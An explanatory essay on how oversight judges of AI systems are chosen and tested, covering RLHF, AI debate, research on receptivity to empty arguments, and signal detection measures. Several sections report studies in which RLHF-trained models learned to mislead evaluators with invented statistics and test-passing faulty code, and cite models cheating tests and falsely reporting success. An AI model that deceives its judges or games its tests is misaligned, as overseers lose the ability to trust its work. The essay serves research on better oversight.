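# Who is persuaded by fluent but empty arguments, and how to choose, test and train the judges of AI systems

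## What an oversight judge does and what makes an argument empty

An oversight judge is a person or model whose verdicts on an AI system's answers or arguments help its developers to train, select or approve that system. Nobody can write down a complete rule for a good legal memo or an honest medical explanation, so developers collect verdicts on examples and train the system to get better ones. If judges reward answers for sounding right, this training produces systems that sound right whether or not they are. Judges are least likely to notice the problem on subjects where the system has more knowledge than they do. Psychologists have studied since 2015 who mistakes impressive wording for substance. AI researchers, working mostly separately, have tested how people judge when AI systems present arguments to them. Anyone assembling a pool of judges needs both literatures, although their findings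 are not easy to combine.

### Who judges AI output

Paid contractors do much of the work. OpenAI has thousands of them, and several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, according to *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that others read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve the company's models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document that accompanies the model's release, lists the tasks the company gives such workers in a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In preference selection, workers pick the better of two answers, and their choices become training data. In adversarial testing, they try to provoke bad behavior, and the results can also inform the decision whether to release a model.

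Companies also hire people who know the subject. Mercor, a San Francisco startup, places tens of thousands of doctors, lawyers and other professionals in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The journalist Josh Dzieza gave one explanation for this spending in a March 2026 article that beSpacific reposted. He wrote that the earlier style of grading had produced chatbots "very good at sounding smart but still too unreliable to be useful", and that AI companies then began paying professionals to write exacting criteria for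 good work. His description fits the problem, though it is a reporter's assessment rather than a measurement.

Written criteria let a model do the scoring. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a rubric splits the quality of an answer into explicit points, a language model assesses each point, and a formula combines the assessments into one number. The result depends heavily on the model that does the assessing. Model judges have also replaced human raters outright, as in AlpacaFarm, a 2023 system cited in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) that used a language model's verdicts in place of human feedback. Mathematics and programming often don't need a model judge, because a computer can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code, and eloquence affects neither check.

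The best-known use of human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their ratings, score highly. It usually goes in three steps. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks by giving every answer a score *r*. In the standard Bradley–Terry form, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

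P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%. In the last step, the language model is trained against the reward model, which strengthens whatever raises the score. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the score only through the raters, who are also influenced by other things. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) names length, persuasiveness and agreement with the rater's own views. If raters pick the longer answer a little more often than its content deserves, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores.

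### When the judge cannot check the answer

RLHF assumes that a person can recognize a good answer on seeing it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes where that assumption fails. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block, and can assess others that they cannot perform, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. But there are also questions where a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after hearing it explained. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise AI systems on such questions.

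Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below one billion. The judge can add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime, but can't count them all. In a consultancy, one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. A consultant with the wrong total can talk knowledgeably about how primes become rarer as numbers grow, and the judge has little basis for a decision except how well the consultant argues.

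In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one, so a win for either is a loss for the other. Irving and colleagues show how this helps with counting the primes in a range. Alice, the first debater, gives a count for the whole range and a count for its lower half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about thirty divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. With some subtraction and that one check, a judge who could never have found the total can catch a false one.

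The general result behind the example comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which covers whatever a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge assessing single answers with no opponent can settle only questions in NP, the class of questions whose solutions are quick to check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the theory required the honest debater to simulate other AI systems for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. They designed debates that the honest side can win with far less effort.

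No theorem covers arguments in ordinary language, so debate there rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater who defends a falsehood has to keep it consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. They present this as an empirical claim, to be tested in each setting. It holds by arithmetic for primes, but in ordinary language it holds only if the judge follows the refutation. That looks doubtful in their example of a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake, and Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge does not know what most of the words mean, so the debaters must keep narrowing the dispute until it reaches a step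 the judge can check unaided.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) applied this worry to human judges. They argued that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. A judge who drops a prejudice once somebody exposes it will reach better verdicts than they could alone, but one who enjoys hearing it confirmed will reach worse ones, because the debaters learn to confirm it. Debate would therefore work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell offered this threshold only as an intuition and said it was unclear which side people are on.

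They also reported a small failure of their own. In an informal debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, the layperson judging it sat through the whole exchange and sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater could not see this and never corrected it. One anecdote proves little about how often this happens, but here the liar won without a rhetorical trick, because the honest debater was wrong about what the judge was thinking. For their next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) likewise allowed judges to interact with the debaters, and it dropped a rule from the original proposal under which a debater caught in a lie automatically lost. Without that rule, the judge must also decide how much a lie matters.

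### What makes an argument empty

An empty argument is text that sounds meaningful or rigorous but gives no reason to believe its conclusion. Frankfurt (1988), in *On Bullshit*, described a similar fault in speakers who don't care whether what they say is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead others away from it, whereas a bullshitter says whatever suits their purpose, which may even turn out to be true. Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever people have to talk about things they don't understand. A language model trained on ratings can be compared to a bullshitter, and Irving and Askell came close to making this comparison when they remarked that such a system might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate best.

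Frankfurt's account is hard for a judge to use because it concerns the author's state of mind, and the judge has only the text. Cohen's *Deeper into Bullshit* starts from the text. It describes academic writing that is "unclarifiable", meaning that it is obscure and any attempt to make it clear produces something that no longer resembles the original. This holds regardless of who wrote the passage or why, even if an admirer repeats it in the sincere belief that it is true. The definition of an empty argument follows Cohen in considering what a text gives its reader and leaving aside the author's motives.

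The standard example comes from psychology. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) opens with the sentence "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", a random assembly of words from Deepak Chopra's Twitter feed. The paper compares it with the same words scrambled: "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract". Neither string means anything, and readers are unlikely to look for a message in the scrambled one. But the first has a subject, a verb and an object in their proper places, which leads readers to assume that somebody meant something by it. A pseudo-profound statement is a grammatical sentence like this one, built from impressive, vague words with no clear meaning. The experiments ask people to rate how profound they find such statements.

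Cohen tests such cases by adding a "not" and checking whether the text becomes any more or less plausible, a method he credits to Arthur J. Brown. "Hidden meaning does not transform unparalleled abstract beauty" seems about as good as the original, so a reader who admired the original had understood nothing in it. Cohen declined to define "clear", and according to the magazine Prospect, Frankfurt objected that this made the whole account depend on an undefined word.

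Irving and colleagues imagine a long proof that includes the statement "Left adjoints are unique". It has an exact meaning to a mathematician, but to most other people its negation sounds just as plausible. By Brown's test they too have grasped nothing, although this time the sentence does have a meaning. In oversight, a judge who knows less than the system being judged will constantly meet such sentences, and cannot tell from failing to understand them whether the text is empty or merely difficult.

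### Three kinds of misleading text

Of the things that can mislead a judge, a meaningless sentence is in principle the easiest to detect. The judge needs no special knowledge, only the habit of asking what a sentence means and the confidence to blame the sentence, rather than their own understanding, when they can't find a meaning.

A weak argument in expert wording is harder to detect. If Theorem 14.2 has nothing to do with Lemma 23.8, Bob's reply about the lemma doesn't support its conclusion, even though every term is defined and the sentence is perfectly clear to a specialist. Cohen separated arguments with gross faults of logic or evidence from unclarifiable text, and noted that the negation test does not apply to them. Judges are also prone to what Liu and colleagues call pro-jargon bias, the tendency to treat technical or professional language as a sign of rigor even when it adds no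 information. To resist this bias, a judge has to check the step from premise to conclusion or make someone else explain it.

A speaker can also argue for a false conclusion from real evidence. Liu and colleagues staged debates about detective stories with known solutions. They told both debaters to use only facts from the story, and assigned one of them to accuse an innocent suspect. That debater can open with a selection of true, incriminating facts, and the judge has not read the story. The argument is not empty, because the facts do give some reason for suspicion. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) describes something similar, which it calls "truth-tracking" bullshit, and gives the example of graphs that are literally accurate but present their data deceptively. It argues that the most prominent philosophical accounts of bullshit fail to cover such cases. A judge cannot detect a misleading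 selection by close reading alone and has to learn what the speaker left out, which is the strongest reason to include an opponent.

Research on receptivity to empty text mostly uses meaningless sentences, whereas oversight judges mostly face weak arguments in expert wording and false conclusions argued from real evidence. Pennycook and colleagues describe their material as a rather extreme point on a spectrum. Such material is useful for research because nobody disputes the right answer, so a high rating can count as a mistake. Real arguments seldom have an undisputed right answer. But a system being trained to win verdicts has little to gain from random buzzwords when it can use a fluent bad argument. Someone who gives "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" the lowest possible rating has noticed that the sentence lacks meaning, but the rating doesn't show whether they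 would look up Theorem 14.2 or ask what the accuser had left out of the story.

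## Deciding which judging errors matter most

Every judge gives some wrong verdicts, and anyone assembling a pool of judges has to decide which errors matter most. That depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number. Thousands of errors with no pattern have little effect on a model trained on the verdicts, but far fewer can teach it a bad habit if they all favor the same kind of answer.

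### Random and systematic error

Suppose judges rate answers from 0 to 100, and careless mistakes, such as misreading a line, typically make each rating 10 points too high or too low. If these errors are independent, the average of n ratings is typically off by 10/√n points, or about 1 point for 100 ratings. Now suppose every judge also adds 5 points to any answer containing statistics, relevant or not. The average of 100 ratings is then about 5 points too high for those answers, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove the error. Systematic errors like this one are predictable, so a model can learn to produce the kinds of answers that trigger them.

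The same thing happens when a reward model learns from comparisons. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, which is a lead of 1.39 points in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the raters start choosing at random in one comparison out of five, the 80% falls to 74% and the lead to 1.05 points, but A still comes first. If they instead favor longer answers, and B is longer, B may come first, and more data will not correct the ranking.

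Random errors still matter because developers need more verdicts to average them out, and averaging is impossible when there is only one verdict, such as a decision to release a model.

### A toy model of selection

The difference grows once a developer uses the scores to choose among answers. A toy model with invented numbers shows by how much. A judge scores each answer like this:

score = a × quality + b × polish + noise

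Polish means anything that pleases the judge without making the answer better. Quality, polish and noise are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights a and b set how strongly the judge responds to quality and to polish. A system writes 16 answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the chosen answer exceeds an average one in each trait by

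expected gain = 1.77 × Cov(trait, score) / SD(score)

Because the terms are independent, the score's covariance is a with quality and b with polish, and its standard deviation is √(a² + b² + 1).

For a judge with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.5, so quality rises by 1.77 × 1/1.5 = 1.18 standard deviations and polish by 0.59. If the same judge barely understands the subject, so that a falls to 0.1 while b stays at 0.5, quality rises by only 0.16 and polish by 0.79. The judge likes polish no more than before, but polish now has five times as much influence on the score as quality. Generating more answers doesn't change this ratio. With the best of 1,000, the multiplier goes up from 1.77 to about 3.24, which raises quality by 0.29 and polish by 1.44.

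The model also shows why accuracy alone is a poor way to compare judges. An erratic judge with a = 0.5, b = 0 and the usual noise would pick the better of two randomly chosen answers about 65% of the time, and so would a biased judge with a = 0.5, b = 1 and no noise. Each raises quality by 0.79 when choosing among 16 answers. Averaging the scores of 25 erratic judges cuts the noise to a fifth and raises the gain to 1.64, but averaging 25 identical biased judges leaves it at 0.79, because they all give the same credit for the same polish.

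So far we have assumed that quality and polish are independent, so selection has never lowered quality. In practice, more polished answers may be worse, for instance when a confident summary leaves out the exceptions. If the correlation between quality and polish is ρ, the covariance of quality with the score becomes a + bρ. For the judge with a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, this is negative when ρ is below −0.2, and the highest-scoring answer is then worse, on average, than one picked at random.

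RLHF goes further than this kind of selection because it changes what the system writes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) mathematically analyzes its effect on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. The analysis assumes perfect optimization, which real training only approximates, and a reward model with unlimited data, so that chance errors average out but bias does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes the result, which is that training pushes a model toward agreement if agreeing with the user had a positive covariance with learned reward among the answers the model gave before training.

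### Confident wording and length

A language model can easily sound confident and write at length, so it matters whether judges reward confidence and length for their own sake. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset themselves for comparison. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers seem to have got this comparison backwards, though the researchers admitted that their own checking was not strictly unbiased.

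Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same answers, and their ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. We can't tell from this correlation whether assertiveness raised the ratings or good answers sounded more assertive. In a separate set of answers, refusals lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. They called this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in other ways too.

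Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, separated wording from content more cleanly. Their participants, most of whom lacked expertise in the subjects, read a model's answer to a question and estimated the chance that it was right. The researchers kept the answer the same but varied the confidence of the wording ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") and the explanation (long, short or none). Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer.

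The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to count as real. In a related experiment, participants scored about 0.6 with the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so these probabilities contained information about correctness that the explanations did not convey.

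Expressed confidence can still be useful to judges. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates were more accurate. Confidence is good evidence if the speaker expresses it only when it is warranted. Training a system on ratings does little to encourage this, because sounding sure earns a higher rating whether the answer is right or wrong. The models in both studies are now old, but it was the readers who made the errors, and newer models do not obviously prevent them. Both studies also used single answers, and padding may have less effect in a debate, where an opponent can point it out.

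### Evidence that training exploits these errors

People reward confidence, but this doesn't prove that training will exploit it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for evidence that it does in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

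For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of such arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded any code that passed the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 freelancers judged the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

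| Task and training signal | Change in how often judges approved | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 pp | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 pp | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 pp | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

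The models became hardly any more accurate. In the first row of the table, judges did worse than chance after the models were trained. Less effort does not explain this, since the judges spent the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and slightly longer on the programs after it. The trained models invented authoritative-looking statistics and defended wrong answers more consistently than the earlier versions, which had sometimes contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

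People often cited the study as proof that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found that the setup was far from ordinary. During training, the software cut the passages so short that GPT-4o judged about 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained, so the model could not learn to answer them correctly. The reward models saw no passage at all and could only reward answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

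They then repeated the general-preferences experiment with full passages for both models, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They also ran a version that kept the newer model and step-by-step reasoning but went back to the shortened passages and a reward model that saw no passage. Accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy, while the other changes were enough to stop the decline. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human judging. For programming, they found a milder version of the fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut off.

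Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They said that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. The first point is a weak defense, because a developer who noticed such truncation would fix it. The second is stronger. A reward model without the passage is like the judge with a = 0.1 in the toy model, and supplying the passage raises a, so the toy model predicts both sets of results. The original study is poor evidence about how often normal training misleads people. But its judges had the passage, and arguments shaped by a grader that lacked it still fooled them, which is a bad sign for any subject where neither the judge nor the reward model can check the answer.

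### How persuasive current models are

Those experiments used small models from 2023. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive much stronger models are, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of their four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. They did not know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

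The AI systems moved opinion further than every group of people they faced. They led ordinary crowdworkers by 8.2 percentage points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Some returned after coaching with the AI system that had beaten them, and it still led them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI system raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a canvasser raised them by 6.6 pence.

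The AI systems' lead over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers made the systems write at human length and speed, which also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People's sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Emphatic wording did not explain the lead, since the AI systems used fewer intensifying words than people did. A pool builder who guards only against a confident tone would therefore miss the large number of specific claims that seems to have persuaded people most.

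These people were not oversight judges. Nobody asked them to find a correct answer or paid them for accuracy, they heard only one side, and on most policy questions a change of opinion is not an error. The effect also faded, from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp among people contacted again five to ten months later. This is reassuring for politics, but it doesn't help with oversight, because a judge usually gives a verdict straight after reading and the developer trains on it.

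### Errors that survive review

Human-reviewed work may still contain errors, and training an AI on the reviews affects which ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* about a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. If training rewards research that human reviewers approve, it removes the errors those reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. The researchers would then have a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if the agents weren't plotting anything.

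An invented example shows how much of this follows from arithmetic. A system makes 100 errors, and reviewers catch 80. Training removes 75 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The system now makes only 25 errors, but reviewers miss 20 of them, so their catch rate has dropped from 80% to 20%. Bowkis and colleagues also make the stronger claim that errors could become harder to spot as training continues. Wen and colleagues provide relevant figures. They calculated the share of wrong outputs that judges approved, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. On those questions, the errors had become more convincing but no rarer, though the faults in the setup limit what one can infer.

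The argument depends on human judgment being flawed in a consistent direction on the tasks that matter. Bowkis and colleagues support this premise with cases from the history of science, such as 19th-century physicists who accepted, without good evidence, that light waves travel through an invisible medium. These cases show that experts can be wrong together, but not how often expert reviewers of safety research are. The experiments on wording and training tested crowdworkers, freelancers and students, so they don't measure this either.

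The argument also applies only if training rewards human approval. Where a computer can run the code or check the proof, training penalizes errors even if reviewers overlook them, and Bowkis and colleagues confine their claim to tasks without clear criteria. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues suggests another limit, since a grader with the relevant evidence can make honesty the easier way to get a high score. Finally, the argument applies only if nothing exposes the errors in time. Other fields often correct themselves when a later experiment fails. But if a safety assessment of a highly capable AI system is wrong, the first sign could be the harm it was meant to prevent. The argument has less force for most legal memos or medical explanations, where the stakes are lower and somebody may find the mistake later.

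Current models do make related errors. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, according to company documents that Bowkis and colleagues cite. But these figures include only the errors that somebody caught, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Counting the errors that reviewers miss requires tasks with known answers. They propose using questions that experts can settle but the judges cannot, finished research projects too recent for the model to have seen, and exercises in which one team hides errors in a set of papers for another to find. They also say that carefully selecting and training judges would improve verdicts, but probably not by enough.

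Someone assembling a pool of judges can use the same kind of question to find the errors a model would exploit. They can change one feature of a wrong answer at a time and record how often each judge accepts it. Suppose one judge accepts 30% of wrong answers whatever their style, while another accepts 10% of those in plain wording and 50% of those with irrelevant statistics. Both accept 30% of an even mix of the two styles, but a model trained on the second judge's verdicts will learn to add statistics, and that judge's error rate will climb toward 50%.

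## Measuring a person's susceptibility to empty text

Psychologists measure susceptibility to empty text with questionnaires in which people rate statements that sound impressive but mean nothing. A person's average rating is called their receptivity. There are separate questionnaires for New Age, physics and business language. They are short and cheap to run, which makes them attractive for choosing oversight judges. However, ratings of empty statements alone can't distinguish people who judge well from people who dislike everything they read, because both can get low scores.

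### Random buzzwords

Pennycook and colleagues took the ten statements in their original Bullshit Receptivity scale from two websites. One shuffles words from Deepak Chopra's tweets into grammatical sentences, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". The other, by Seb Pearce, does the same with a list of profound-sounding words he compiled. The researchers told participants that the statements came from "relevant websites" and asked them to think about what each one might mean, then rate it from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound").

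In the first study, 279 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada gave an average rating of 2.6, where 2 means "somewhat profound" and 3 means "fairly profound". About 27% averaged above 3, and only 18% averaged below 2. More than a third of the students failed a check on whether they had read some instructions, but the results were similar with those students excluded.

Psychologists usually report a scale's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how consistently people respond across its items, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. The ten statements had an alpha of 0.82, and a longer version with 20 statements reached 0.93 among paid online workers. Those workers also rated ten of Chopra's real tweets, which the researchers had picked for their vagueness, as slightly more profound than the random sentences (2.77 against 2.46). The two sets of ratings had a correlation of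 0.88, so what the scale measures is not specific to computer-generated sentences.

However, a high alpha does not show that a scale measures the right thing. In a later study, 114 people also rated mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". Four out of five ratings were 1, as they should be, but 22 people gave unusually high ones. The mundane statements had an alpha of 0.93 with those 22 people included and 0.35 without them. Most of the apparent reliability therefore came from a minority who found almost anything somewhat profound. The same habit can raise the alpha of a scale made of empty statements.

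### Altered laws of physics

In *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020) replaced the central words of physical laws with random words from a physics glossary. One altered law refers to "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". People rated how truthful each statement was, from 1 ("not at all truthful") to 5 ("very truthful"), and the ten altered laws had an internal consistency (alpha) of 0.83. A separate group of 200 people rated how scientific the statements sounded, giving the altered laws 4.59 out of 5 and the New Age statements 2.15.

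In two of their three studies, about 900 people also rated ten real laws of physics, which averaged 3.01, compared with 2.75 for the nonsense. Evans and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.62 for the gap between a person's two averages. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about a third of the participants rated the nonsense at least as true as the real laws.

Evans and colleagues worried that the real laws were too hard. One says, in more formal language, that no engine can take heat from a source at a single temperature and turn all of it into work. Few people without training in physics could confirm that. They defended the scale by noting that the real laws got about the same average rating as the motivational quotations in earlier research on profundity, and that the gap between real and altered laws was related to other traits in much the same way as before. The comparison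 of averages is weak because truth and profundity are different questions. People who have no idea and pick the middle of the scale would also produce an average near 3. Reading text beyond one's own knowledge is realistic for an oversight judge, but a small gap between ratings of real and altered laws may reflect a lack of physics knowledge as much as gullibility.

### Corporate statements

The newest of the three scales is for the workplace. Littrell (2026), in *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale*, developed it in four studies with 1,018 working adults in the United States and Canada. Littrell distinguishes corporate bullshit from ordinary jargon, which can sound just as strange to outsiders. He told Fortune (2026) that bullshit, unlike jargon, is meant to impress but fails to be accurate, meaningful or helpful.

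Littrell wrote a generator in Excel that, according to PostQuantum's *Science Confirms What Large Corporate Survivors Already Knew*, takes the sentence structure of real quotations from Fortune 500 executives and fills it with random buzzwords from annual reports and industry publications. One generated sentence begins "Working at the intersection of cross-collateralization and blue-sky thinking". People rated how much "business savvy" each statement expressed on a five-point scale from none at all to a great deal (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026, *New study finds link between receptivity to “corporate bullshit” and weaker leadership*).

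Accounts of the first study differ on how many statements it used. Insurance Business' *‘Corporate Bull----’* counts 20 generated statements and 10 real quotations, while Chuniversiteit's *Corporate bullshit considered harmful* counts 10 of each. The finished scale has 20 items, and its short form has 10. Insurance Business describes the reliability of both as high but gives no alpha. The generated statements may have impressed people less than the New Age ones did. Price, in *Don't Work Where Bullshit Is the Job*, reports an average rating of 1.82 out of 5, though it is unclear from his wording whether this is for one statement or all of them.

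Littrell used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people tend to rate alike. The generated statements formed one group and the real quotations another, so the scale measures something other than a general liking for corporate speech. But Price notes that several real quotations fell into the generated group, and according to Chuniversiteit, Littrell excluded six statements because many people could barely tell real statements from generated ones.

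Excluding these statements makes sense if the aim is a clean scale. But a real quotation isn't always meaningful, and some executives may have said things as empty as the statements generated in Excel. The excluded statements are also hard to classify, and an oversight judge can't skip an answer for that reason, so a scale without them will make judging look easier than it is.

### Why a low score can mislead

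Someone who gives every statement the lowest rating gets the best possible score on all three scales, but would be useless as an oversight judge because they would reject good answers along with bad ones. A general tendency to rate things high or low is called response bias, and it clearly affects these ratings. In the fourth study by Pennycook and colleagues, people who rated empty statements highly also tended to rate motivational quotations highly, with a correlation of 0.43. Evans and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.62, between belief in altered laws and belief in real ones.

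A simple remedy is to subtract a person's average rating of empty statements from their average rating of meaningful ones. The difference measures sensitivity, which is how well a person tells the two kinds apart. Someone who rates everything 1, or everything 5, has a sensitivity of zero. Pennycook and colleagues tried this with 232 online workers, who rated ten random sentences and ten quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain". The quotations averaged 3.13 and the random sentences 2.29, a difference of 0.84 points.

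Subtraction has a cost, because it removes what the two averages have in common but keeps the measurement error in both. The reliability of a difference score is

(SD₁²α₁ + SD₂²α₂ − 2r·SD₁·SD₂) / (SD₁² + SD₂² − 2r·SD₁·SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the two averages, α₁ and α₂ their alphas, and r the correlation between them. For the random sentences, the standard deviation was 0.82 and the alpha 0.89. For the quotations, they were 0.67 and 0.80. With a correlation of 0.43, the reliability of the difference comes to about 0.75, lower than either alpha. One person's difference score is then typically off by about 0.4 points, roughly half the average difference. That is good enough to study groups but poor for choosing between two applicants. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, it would take about 30 statements of each kind to raise the reliability to 0.90.

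The difference between the two averages would be less reliable on the physics scale, because those averages are more strongly correlated. If the real laws had the same alpha as the altered ones, the reliability of the difference would be about 0.56.

### Separating sensitivity from response bias

Signal detection theory offers a more careful way to do the same thing. It assumes that each statement gives the reader some impression of meaning, and that the reader accepts the statement if the impression is stronger than a personal threshold, t. The strength of these impressions follows a standard normal distribution for empty statements. For meaningful statements, the distribution has the same width but its average is higher by d′ ("d-prime"). A reader who can't tell the two kinds apart has a d′ of 0.

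Nobody can observe these impressions, but two percentages are enough to estimate d′. Hits are the share of meaningful statements that a person accepts, and false alarms are the share of empty statements that they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In the model, z(hits) equals d′ − t, and z(false alarms) equals −t. Subtracting the second from the first removes the threshold:

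d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Response bias is the distance between the threshold and the midpoint of the two distributions, which is t − d′/2. In terms of the two percentages, this is

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A negative c means that the person accepts too readily, and a positive c means that they are reluctant to accept anything.

Suppose three candidates for a pool of judges each read 20 meaningful and 20 empty statements and say whether each statement means something. The numbers are invented.

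| Candidate | Meaningful statements accepted | Empty statements accepted | Correct answers out of 40 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 14 | 24 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 25 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| C | 16 | 4 | 32 | 1.68 | 0 |

C is by far the best of the three at telling meaningful statements from empty ones, despite accepting one more empty statement than B. A pool builder who looks only at receptivity would hire B, who accepted the fewest empty statements. But B also rejected 12 of the 20 meaningful ones and is hardly better than A at telling the two kinds apart. A and B differ mainly in how readily they accept statements of either kind.

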